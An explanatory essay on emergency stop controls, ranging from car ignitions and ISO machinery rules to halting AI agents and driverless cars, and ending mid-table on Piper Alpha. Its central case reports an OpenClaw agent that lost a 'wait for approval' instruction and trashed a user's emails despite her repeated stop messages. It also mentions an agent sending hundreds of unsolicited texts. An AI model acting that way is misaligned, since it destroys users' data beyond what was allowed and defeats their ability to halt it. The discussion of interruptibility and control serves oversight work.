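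The hold was plausibly meant to keep a driver who brushed the button on a motorway from losing the engine. But it made the emergency action different from the everyday one, so a driver who had switched the car off hundreds of times with a short press had learned a habit that did not work at speed. Saylor was in a borrowed car and may not have had even that much practice. A driver who tries two short presses and sees no effect can reasonably conclude that the button is broken. The hold also takes three seconds, in which a car at 100 miles an hour covers 440 feet, but a driver who knew about it could at least have started it immediately.

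The button was in plain view on the dashboard, but the driver also had to find the right way to press it, and nothing about its appearance showed how.

In December 2011 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, proposed a standard way to shut off the engine of a moving car with keyless ignition. Manufacturers used different methods, so drivers who changed or rented cars could not be sure that pressing the button the same way would work. The proposal also covered people who got out of keyless cars without switching off the engine or shifting into park. By 2018 NHTSA had not made the proposal a binding rule. A standard method is most useful to people in unfamiliar cars, but they are unlikely to demand one because few drivers think about how to shut off the engine at speed until they have to.

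### Rules for placing and marking a stop

ISO 13850, the machinery standard, addresses most of these failures. It was written for physical machines, so the software equivalents given here are inferences from its rules, not requirements.

**Location.** A machine needs an emergency stop at each station from which someone operates it, unless a risk assessment shows that one is unnecessary there, and anywhere else the assessment shows a need. Escalators have buttons at the top and bottom because people get caught there and others are standing nearby. Similarly, the stop for an AI agent should be on every screen from which someone runs or watches the agent, and in alerts. If the first sign of trouble is a phone message, a link in it to the right control can remove most of the search.

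**Reach.** ISO calls for the device to be directly accessible to the operator and to anyone else who may need it, with hand-operated buttons between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. Measures against accidental presses must not make the button harder to reach. Someone trying to stop an AI agent is more likely to be blocked by an expired password, a missing permission, or a login code sent to a phone in another room than by a physical obstacle. Whoever is on duty, including overnight, should therefore already have access on the device they will be using.

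**Colour.** The button must be red, and any background behind it should be yellow as far as practicable. The combination works because people have learned to associate it with emergency stops. Software designers also use red for error messages, delete buttons and unread notification counts, so colour doesn't help people find a stop button on a page that already has several red items. A console for running agents should reserve one strong colour for the emergency stop. The button should also have a plain word on it, since some people can't distinguish red from green.

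**One action.** ISO's requirement of a single human action rules out a sequence of menus. It also counts against "Are you sure?" dialog boxes and forms that require a reason, which an organisation can ask for after the agent has halted. Confirmation boxes do prevent accidental clicks, as the three-second hold did in the Lexus, so removing them makes accidental halts more likely. Those halts matter less if staff can easily resume the agent's work. If designers insist on a hold, the screen should at least start a visible countdown at the first touch, so that a person who presses too briefly sees that they need to keep holding. Because halting an agent may require several steps at different layers, the one button should trigger all of them.

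A stop control is easier to find when it is in the same place and works the same way everywhere. A voluntary US standard for escalators puts the buttons at both ends, on the right-hand side of a person facing the steps, so someone who knows one escalator knows roughly where to look on the next. Drivers of keyless cars lacked this consistency. Companies that use several AI agents may also have several consoles, where the controls are called "pause", "cancel", "disable" or "end session" and differ in what they halt. An engineer who moves between them can easily pick the wrong one. The company may not be able to change each supplier's product, but it can build its own page that has the same button for every agent and passes the command on to each.

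**An inactive button must not look active.** This rule matters most for portable control panels, which workers can unplug from one machine and carry to another. Somebody may run to an unplugged panel and press its red button while the machine keeps running. ISO therefore requires designers to prevent this confusion, for example with buttons that light up only when connected, covers that close over disconnected buttons, or storage that keeps unplugged panels out of sight.

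Software can easily display a stop button that doesn't stop the agent. A web page may still show the button after losing its connection, or the button may belong to an earlier version of the agent or close only the chat window. A console can guard against a lost connection by checking it every few seconds and, when the check fails, replacing the button with a clear warning and the location of another control that works. It should also show, next to the button, exactly which agents the button will halt.

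SPAR-H penalises a misleading interface more heavily than a poor one. That order makes sense for a dead button, because someone who presses it may walk away thinking the system has stopped, while someone who can't find a button knows it and keeps looking.

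## Where the stop controls of an AI agent are

The stop controls of an AI agent may be spread across a chat app, a computer in another room and the websites of several companies, and they don't all stop the same things. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used her phone to try to stop an agent that was clearing out her inbox.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

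Yue was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, so she gave it her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval. In posts on X, reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), she explains that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

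The agent began trashing and archiving emails by the hundred. Yue's screenshots show that she sent it four messages in about three minutes while it went on issuing commands. One command, annotated "Nuclear option", would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't already on a list of emails to keep. Her messages did not stop the agent, so she ran to the Mac mini. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on the machine.

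Yue had noticed the problem by 6:00 p.m. and by 6:01 had decided to stop the agent. Yue spent the remaining time finding a control that worked.

There probably was one on her phone. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a change to the software, shows the old code beside the new. The old code recognised the command "/stop" and six plain words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the entire message. Capital letters made no difference, but an extra word or even an exclamation mark did. None of Yue's messages qualified. The change turned two of them into stop commands, and the release notes for version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026), add a third, "do not do that":

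| Time | Yue's message | Stop command in the old code? | In version 2026.2.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

PC Gamer (2026) also points out that Yue never sent the word "stop" by itself, and quotes an X user who told her that doing so would have aborted whatever the agent was doing. It probably would have, but Yue did not say which version she was running. A stop command can also fail at particular moments. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) lists a fix for a bug that made "/stop" do nothing during a compaction requested by the user. Yue's compaction was automatic, and nothing shows that this bug affected her.

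People talk to these agents in sentences all day, so a sentence is natural to type in a hurry. PC Gamer nevertheless found it strange that she hadn't tried the stop word on its own, and even raised the possibility that the episode was invented. OpenClaw's developers sensibly changed the control to fit what people type. In the same release, they also made it accept punctuation at the end and stop words in several other languages.

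The list has changed again since then. OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes "halt" but no longer lists "wait", one of the original six. A user who learned "wait" in February may find that it no longer works.

### Why a typed request differs from a stop command

OpenClaw's harness compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases. If the message matches, as "stop" does, the harness ends the run without involving the model. Any other message goes to the model as text, and what happens next depends on the model's output. This includes "stop deleting my email", even though it looks like the same kind of message as "stop" on a phone screen.

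Asking an agent to stop is slower, as well as less certain, than using a stop control. According to OpenClaw, a message that arrives during a run reaches the model by default the next time the harness calls it, at the next "model boundary". If the harness is running a command that trashes a thousand emails, the request waits until that command finishes. Users can also choose a setting that holds new messages until the run ends, so a request to stop would arrive after the damage was done.

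Another setting, "interrupt", aborts the current run whenever a new message arrives. It would have suited Yue, since even her question at 6:00 would have ended the run. The drawback is that the agent starts over whenever its user adds a detail, but this may be worth accepting for an agent that can delete things.

Yue's original instruction to wait for approval was also a request, and it existed only as text in the conversation, so compaction could remove it. If the agent's credential had let it read email but not trash it, the restriction would have held even if the summary left out her instruction. The agent later told Yue that it remembered her rule and had broken it, but her question had just repeated the rule, so the answer is poor evidence that the model still had the instruction when it broke it. For the same reason, a person confirming a halt should check the inbox instead of asking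 the agent whether it has stopped.

Strict matching prevents false stops. If every message containing "stop" ended the run, a user who wrote "stop by the pharmacy page and check the opening hours" would end it by accident. Visible escalator buttons involve a similar trade-off. The harness could match more loosely while the agent tidies an inbox, where an accidental halt wastes perhaps a minute, than during a database migration, where it could do much more harm.

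Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes the commands for an assistant that people address by name in a chat. A command is "@Claude" followed by one of a few exact words that begin with an exclamation mark, and it triggers a fixed action instead of an ordinary reply. Few people will type such a command by accident, but users have to remember it. With a stop button next to the text box, they have nothing to memorise.

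### Seven places to halt an agent

Stop commands and stop buttons act on the harness. People can also halt an agent from outside the harness by taking away something it needs. The table compares the options for an agent like Yue's or a company's equivalent. Its speeds are estimates based on how each mechanism works, not measurements, so a company should time its own controls.

| Where | Who can reach it | How fast it acts | What it can leave running | What else it can break |
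|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | People from whom the agent accepts commands | Seconds, if the harness recognises the phrase | Background programs, scheduled tasks, instructions already sent | Other work queued in the same conversation |
| Stop button in the interface | Anyone logged in to the agent's console | Seconds | Much the same | Other runs in the same session |
| Harness process | Anyone with sufficient access to the computer | Seconds, after getting to the computer or logging in | Programs started separately, jobs at other companies, schedules that resume on restart | Every agent that the harness runs, and the chat commands |
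| Credentials | The owner or administrator of each account | From seconds to an hour or more, if the service honours sessions already open | Work on the local machine, and anything using a different credential | Other programs that share the credential |
| Network access | Whoever manages the computer or network | Seconds after the block takes effect | Local programs, jobs already accepted elsewhere | Remote monitoring, and other programs on the same connection |
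| Hosting account | Its administrators and the hosting company | Seconds to minutes | Jobs and messages held by other companies | Everything else hosted in the account |
| Model service | The holder of the model account, or the provider | At the next request to the model | Scripts and loops already running | Every product that uses the same model account |

Every control in the table has drawbacks. Those near the top are quick and precise, but they don't stop work that the agent has handed to other software. Those near the bottom tend to affect more unrelated work, and fewer people have access to them.

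**Chat message and stop button.** OpenClaw's stop command ends the current run, clears messages waiting in the queue and stops sub-agents, the extra agents that the main one started to share the work. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the reply gives the number of sub-agents stopped, so a person who expected five and sees three knows to keep looking. The "Stop" button in the web console also aborts the run, but fragments of the agent's last answer may still appear on the screen afterwards, so a user could think the agent was still running.

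Programs that the agent has started in the background have to be stopped separately. The help page tells users to end one by asking the agent to run a kill command. This again depends on the model, so it may fail if the agent is ignoring its user's messages. A person with access to the computer can kill the background program directly.

The stop command also works only for permitted senders. According to the how-to site All Things How, OpenClaw ignores commands from anyone not on its list. If a colleague sees the emails vanishing and texts "stop" from their own phone, the agent may not stop. Strangers shouldn't be able to control an agent, but a company can add whoever is on duty to the list beforehand.

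**Harness process.** Yue ended up using a control at this level. OpenClaw has a command that shuts down its main process, the Gateway. All Things How warns that people often confuse this command with the "/stop" message, which ends only the current session. After the shutdown, according to the site, a test connection to the Gateway should fail. If it succeeds, a duplicate Gateway may be running.

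Closing the software that runs an agent can postpone a scheduled task without cancelling it. When someone reopens Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, it runs the tasks it missed while the app was closed (Willison, 2026). An employee who closes the app in an emergency and opens it the next morning to investigate could set off the task they were trying to stop. They should find the schedule and cancel the task before restarting normal work.

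Schedules also differ within one product. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, for an agent called Hermes, describes a "heartbeat" that repeats a prompt within one session and stops when that session's process ends. It directs users to a separate command for schedules that should outlast the session. Jobs set up with that command can still run after the user ends the session.

**Revoking a credential** is often the best way to stop one kind of damage. If an agent is deleting email, cutting off its access to the mailbox stops it no matter how many sub-agents and loops are involved. Many email providers let account owners do this from a web page, so Yue could perhaps have done it from her phone if she knew which page to use.

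An agent may have many credentials. *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (Krebs on Security, 2026) cites the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, who found that an OpenClaw configuration file contains every credential the agent uses. Revoking the email credential leaves the agent's access to the calendar and cloud storage in place. The owner should keep a list of the accounts, without passwords, somewhere other than the machine they may be trying to shut down.

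Some services also check a credential only when a program connects. In the example of the deleted customer records, an engineer might revoke the agent's database password, but the deletions would continue because the connection was already open. The engineer would have to close the connection as well.

Revoking an agent's credentials is much less disruptive if only that agent uses them. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends listing all of a company's agents and giving each workload its own identity, whose access staff can revoke through the cloud platform's existing controls. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests credentials that expire automatically, which would eventually cut off an agent's access even if nobody was watching. But with a one-hour credential, an agent deleting 200 records a minute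 could delete 12,000 before it expired, so expiry should be a backup for staff who can act sooner.

**Network access, hosting and the model.** Cutting the network connection stops an agent from reaching outside services, including the model if it runs elsewhere. But a script on the agent's machine can keep deleting local files. The cut may also disable the remote login staff would use to check for this, so they should make sure they have another way in. Shutting down the machine through its hosting account also stops local programs, along with any other agents on the machine.

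Cutting off the model is the least reliable of the seven controls for halting work in progress. One command in Yue's screenshots carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If the agent had written an ordinary loop, as the comment suggests, cutting off the model would have prevented the agent from planning its next task, but the loop could have continued deleting email without any further output from the model.

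These controls can stop an agent from sending more messages, but none of them can recall what it has already sent. The Daily Star mentions Chris Boyd, a software engineer who gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account, which it then used to send more than 500 unsolicited messages. Yue was luckier, because archived emails still exist and trashed ones can usually be recovered for a while.

### What suppliers document

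The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, looked for documented ways to stop each one. It found none for four products that act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the automations people build with n8n. For some business platforms, the only option it found was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

The count of four out of 30 is based on documentation, so it may be less reassuring than it sounds. A product can have a stop button that isn't in its manual, or a documented stop command that fails if the user adds an exclamation mark. OpenClaw's command was documented when Yue needed it. The index is therefore better for finding products to ask questions about than for judging whether a stop would work.

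It also describes products as they were in 2025, and suppliers can change them quickly. OpenClaw rewrote its stop phrases within days of Yue's post. A company that relies on one of the four named products should check the current version, then test its stop control on a harmless task.

Some platforms can only shut down all agents at once. Suppose a company runs 40 agents, and one is sending customers the wrong invoices. Staff then have to weigh the wrong invoices against interrupting 39 other jobs, which takes time and gives them a reason to wait. A separate control for each agent makes the decision easier, as long as the console also has one button that stops them all when nobody knows which agent is responsible.

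### Putting the stop outside the agent

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on running AI agents, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, including by restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the model when necessary. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* calls this an emergency shutdown capability that lets an organisation rapidly "pull the plug".

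The two cuts that the NCSC mentions complement each other. Cutting off the model prevents the agent from planning anything new, and cutting the network keeps scripts it has already started from reaching anything outside the machine. Neither cut stops damage on the machine itself or work that other companies have already accepted. Staff can stop the damage by shutting down the machine, but to stop the work they have to contact those companies or cancel the jobs through the companies' own controls.

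The NCSC also advises organisations to separate three parts of the system where possible: the place where the agent's actions run, the supporting infrastructure, and the service that runs the model. Staff can then stop one part without shutting down the others. For example, if the logging system runs on a different machine from the agent, staff can shut down the agent's machine and still read the logs to see what the agent was doing.

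The NCSC warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, because these can fail or an agent may get around them. OpenClaw's stop phrases are a safeguard of this kind. They are worth having because they are quick, but a company also needs a control that works when the harness does not respond. The NCSC intends to replace this provisional advice with formal guidance.

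The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including Yue, adopts a similar principle called "interruptibility". It requires that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The report recommends that developers build shutdown and override controls outside the agent's "reasoning loop", which rules out relying on a typed request.

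This requires much more than ISO's emergency stop, which only has to halt the machine. Pausing and redirecting are useful when a person suspects a problem but isn't sure. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM researchers, which starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources and ends with a permanent shutdown. Acting early is less risky for a person who can slow an agent down than for one who can only shut it down.

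A speed limit also reduces the damage done before anyone notices a problem. In the earlier example, the agent deleted 200 records a minute, or 1,800 in nine minutes. If the harness had allowed only 20 a minute, the agent would have deleted 180 in that time, even if nobody had found the control any faster. The limit would also slow ordinary work, since deleting 2,000 records that should go would take 100 minutes instead of ten. The company could apply it only to actions that are hard to undo.

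Reversal is the most ambitious part of the definition. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google Cloud proposal for "undo stacks", which would group an agent's actions into bundles that people can reverse together. This could work when an agent moves emails between folders, because the harness only has to record the old location. But reversing an invoice that a customer has already paid requires a refund and an apology. The report assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects in the environment where it runs to whoever controls that environment. In practice, that may be the company using the agent, the platform that hosts it, or both.

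The report leaves the permanent retirement of agents to future work, including tasks such as revoking credentials, ending sub-agents and background tasks, releasing cloud resources and preserving evidence. Most of these tasks also arise after an emergency stop. Until there is a standard method, each organisation has to make its own list of what its agents can leave behind, which an engineer can do more reliably before an emergency than during one.

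## Stopping a driverless car from outside

Police officers, firefighters and passengers sometimes need to stop a driverless car or get it out of the way. Waymo's cars make over half a million trips a week in American cities, by the company's count. Summer Yue owned the computer her agent was running on, so she could shut everything down once she reached it, but a firefighter who finds a driverless taxi stopped across a street has no account or password for it.

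### What Waymo asks responders to do

The instructions are in Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers the company's white Jaguar I-PACE. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Recognise the car by the sensors on its roof and the company's name on its side, and note the licence plate.
2. Open a door, because the car will not drive itself while any door is open. If the doors are locked, ask Waymo to unlock them, or break a window if there is no time.
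3. Contact Waymo through its 24-hour hotline, a QR code on the side windows, or any of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel, which start a call with the company's staff.
4. Give a name, an agency and the car's plate or location, and ask the staff to authorise manual mode. They may ask for proof of identity.
5. Check that manual mode is on by trying to change gear or to switch the car on or off.
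6. Drive the car out of the way, switch it off, or have a flatbed truck take it away.

Opening a door is a good emergency stop for a car that is already stationary. It takes one action and no permission, and everybody knows how to do it. The door has to stay open, though, until a responder has switched the car off or cut its 12-volt supply.

Moving the car is harder, because a responder needs Waymo's permission to drive it. Until Waymo's staff authorise manual mode, the start-stop button won't turn the car off, and the gear selector and parking brake don't respond. These controls look the same as in any other Jaguar, so an officer who tries them could easily conclude that the car has broken down. ISO's rule about inactive buttons is meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

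If responders can't reach Waymo, they may move the car by whatever means are appropriate, although this will probably damage its sensors. A fire crew stuck behind a stalled taxi would want to know this, but Waymo put it in a note at the bottom of its guide's page on towing. The crew may not have the guide with them. Culver City Police Department's training bulletin *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024) referred officers to a copy in the watch commander's office.

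### The San Francisco blackout

San Francisco's firefighters have recorded problems with driverless cars for years. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes fire department memos about at least 68 incidents in which cars from Waymo or Cruise, Waymo's main rival at the time, interfered with responders or otherwise worried them.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stalled at junctions. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, gives Waymo's figures for the affected area, where 829 cars had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but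 that figure counts stoppages, which averaged almost two per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it, but people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

One of the stalled cars blocked a fire engine in Chinatown. The times below come from SFMTA, except for the time of the mayor's text message, which comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

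| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:32 | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and message driverless car companies to avoid the area |
| 5:36 | The first crew arrives |
| 5:37 | Dispatchers send the companies a second message |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo's hotline about a car blocking Grant Avenue, with another fire crew stuck behind it |
| 5:45 | The dispatcher is on hold |
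| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the car |
| 5:53 | The dispatcher is still on hold |

The dispatcher had found the right control, a telephone number, but nobody at the other end was free to help. The same thing happened when an ambulance that set out at 5:14 met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

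Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the hotline, mostly on hold. One call took 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged under three and a half, though dispatchers may have given up on some of those. Waymo had already had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers in another emergency made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

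A hotline is especially likely to fail in a blackout because the blackout that stalls the cars also increases the number of calls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people staff the line and each call takes five minutes, so they can handle 120 calls an hour. On a normal day they get 30 an hour, and nobody waits long. If a blackout brings 180 an hour, the queue grows by 60 calls every hour, and someone who rings after two hours waits for an hour. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that a surge in requests for remote assistance had delayed its answers. It has since given hotline staff more training and set up a system to prioritise urgent problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car, a figure needed to judge how large an emergency the hotline can handle.

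Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. Waymo reported suspending it at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

The procedure can work much faster when one car is in trouble instead of hundreds. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer got in and drove the Waymo out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that the blockage lasted two minutes and that officers reached Waymo's staff quickly, although getting through had previously taken them up to three minutes.

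### A car that will not stop

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US 101, a freeway south of San Francisco, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that several officers had to block the car's path with their own vehicles before it stayed back, and that the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

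Waymo's guide would not have helped the officers much. Waymo designs its cars to pull over when a police vehicle behind them flashes its lights, but the guide has no procedure for a moving car that fails to do so. Nobody can open its door at speed, and at 65 miles an hour a car travels more than half a mile during even a 30-second phone call. Blocking the car worked, but it put the officers at risk of a collision.

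Passengers can be just as powerless. In May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone with police chasing it. Slade told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that he thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo pointed out that the incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It had already paused freeway rides once that year, after seven cars drove into closed lanes on 18 May, and had recalled all 3,871 of its cars to update their software. The DMV's ban came five days after the incident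 on Interstate 280, where officers had needed to stop one car within seconds.

### California's rules on response lines and overrides

The DMV had adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, as California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) records. The parts on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. They address the failures of the December blackout fairly directly:

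- Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.
- Local emergency officials can electronically order companies to clear an area. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* gives the time limit as two minutes.
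- Companies must update their plans for working with responders every year. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* also lists requirements on access to the manual override, two-way communication and training.

If the two-minute rule had applied in December, and dispatchers had sent an order at 5:32 instead of a request, Waymo would have had to clear the area around Grant Avenue by 5:34, two minutes before the first fire crew arrived. But an order to leave only helps if the car can drive away. On 4 July 2026, three days after the rules took effect, Waymos got stuck in traffic around San Francisco's fireworks and trapped shuttle buses carrying thousands of people (News Anyway, *San Francisco AV Regulations*, 2026). Lurie then asked the state to make companies prove, before large deployments, that they can clear disabled cars quickly and cope with surges in traffic.

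The 30-second rule governs how soon the company responds, but a responder may still have to wait for the car to move. Another California law will limit that wait. From 1 July 2028, companies will face penalties if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. They will also have to provide local technicians and report their response times. The 40-minute ambulance delay in December would probably have led to a penalty. The two-minute blockage in Austin was far below the limit, though two minutes can matter a great deal after a shooting.

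NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, wrote to driverless car developers on 8 July 2026 about a pattern of their cars interfering with emergency responders. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and told the companies to focus on the problem immediately.

### Whether the training works

Waymo trains police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews in person. In December 2024 it reported having trained more than 15,000 people from over 75 agencies (Waymo, 2024), and on its *First Responders* web page Waymo now reports more than 35,000 from over 150. In December 2025 Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, launched an online course for emergency services and tow-truck operators (GHSA, 2025). At the March hearing, a Waymo representative said the company had helped train 1,000 San Francisco responders online.

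These numbers show how many people took the training, but don't measure how quickly they can move a car afterwards. Waymo also announced in 2024 that outside reviewers had confirmed the safety of its responder programme, but they assessed the programme itself, not its results on the street. A useful test would compare how long trained and untrained officers take to move a stalled car.

The Jalopnik article *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, whose writer has trained as a first responder, says the online slides explain the car well and cover how to disable it. But for a car that doesn't respond, it says, they offer little beyond calling the number on its side. San Francisco's dispatchers ended up on hold in that situation.

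Training also can't make up for a car that behaves differently from what responders have learned. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told federal regulators that Waymos often fail to respond to officers' hand signals, contrary to what the company had told responders. San Francisco's assistant police chief, Nicole Jones, complained that officers have to put their heads inside the car to talk to remote staff, which more training wouldn't fix either. She wants microphones on the outside. WIRED obtained a recording of the private meeting where both made these comments.

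### Why companies restrict the override

Waymo has reason to make responders ask before they drive its cars. If anyone could switch a car to manual mode, a thief could drive off in it, perhaps with a passenger in the back. As with the escalator buttons, making a control easier to use also makes it easier to misuse. Waymo's design sensibly lets anyone hold a stationary car still by keeping a door open, but allows only people its staff have approved to drive it.

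Relying on a phone call for approval is the weak point. A company could instead verify emergency agencies in advance and give their dispatchers a code that unlocks manual mode for one car at a time, so that dispatchers would not have to wait on hold for 53 minutes. Codes can leak, so the company would need to log each use and change the codes regularly.

According to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, Waymo told reporters that responders had asked for the ability to move its cars. The company said it does not want this to become the default and prefers its cars to move out of the way by themselves. Responders can reasonably want an override for emergencies without wanting the job of clearing the streets. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency department, complained at the hearing that police and firefighters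 were becoming roadside assistance for the company, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the city was relying on responders too much.

Companies also have a reason not to make every car halt at the first sign of trouble, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance. A driverless car that can't continue should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". A legal scholar quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society has argued for years that the term needs a minimum standard. On this view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably shouldn't count as "level 4", the class of vehicles that can reach a safe state without human help.

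Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company directed its fleet to pull over and park during the blackout, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Stopping all the cars where they were would have been faster, but it would have left more of them in the way of fire engines. A stop command for a driverless car should therefore make it pull over first whenever it can still do so safely.

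## Who may order a stop, and why people hesitate

A firefighter may need Waymo's permission to drive a stalled taxi out of the way. Airline pilots know how to abandon a landing and can do it without asking anyone, but when airline rules require it, they nearly always land anyway.

### Unstable landings

In a go-around, pilots abandon a landing, climb away and usually try again. Airlines generally require one when an aircraft is "unstable" below a set height, for instance too fast, off its path or not yet set up for landing. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. In a million approaches, that means about 40,000 unstable ones, leading to about 1,200 go-arounds and 38,800 landings that pilots should have abandoned.

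*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the study behind that announcement, estimates that going around could prevent about half of all aviation accidents, though it describes the underlying analyses as somewhat subjective. Blajev and Curtis surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent unstable approach. Some pilots had both landed from one and gone around from another in the past five years. The researchers randomly chose which event each of these pilots would describe, so differences between those who described a landing and those who described a go-around are more likely to come from the situation than from the type of pilot.

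The two groups were almost equally confident that they could fly a go-around, scoring 5.3 out of 6. But pilots describing a go-around rated the risk of the approach at 4.2 out of 6, compared with 2.4 for those describing a landing. These ratings rely on memory, and a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less dangerous than it seemed at the time.

Pilots who landed were also more likely to say that their company's criteria for a go-around were unrealistic, that they felt pressure from the crew to land, and that the authority structure in the cockpit discouraged them from calling for a go-around. Of these pilots, 13% recalled someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 56% of the pilots who went around.

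Fear of punishment for going around (abandoning a landing) seems to have mattered little. In each group of pilots, at most 7% said their company reprimanded people for it. But no more than half said their company reprimanded people for landing from an unstable approach, so breaking the rule against it often had no consequences. Many pilots who landed from an unstable approach regretted it afterwards.

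The researchers also surveyed airline managers, but only 164 of 880 visits to the survey site produced a completed questionnaire, which Blajev and Curtis take as a sign that managers were disengaged. A couple of airlines reported off the record that their pilots complied nearly 100% of the time, so the 3% figure isn't a fixed limit on compliance.

Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts, which remove some of the judgement and don't depend on a junior pilot's willingness to challenge a captain. They also favour spoken checks that the crew must make on every approach. Because a pilot has to speak every time, the crew can treat silence as a warning. When pilots speak up only about problems, silence may mean that all is well, that they missed the problem, or that they were afraid to mention it.

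### Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded and lost its communications. Managers on two other North Sea platforms had to decide how to interpret its silence. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers.

Piper Alpha shared an oil pipeline to shore with two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan. The explosion broke the oil pipe on Piper Alpha, and an emergency valve apparently failed to close fully, so oil that the other two platforms were still pumping could flow back onto the burning one. It fed a fire beneath the high-pressure gas lines, which burst one after another. The times come from *Piper Alpha*, Macleod and Richardson's account based on Lord Cullen's public inquiry.

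| Time (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | First explosion on Piper Alpha |
| 22:20 | The gas line from Tartan bursts |
| 22:40 | Tartan starts shutting down oil production |
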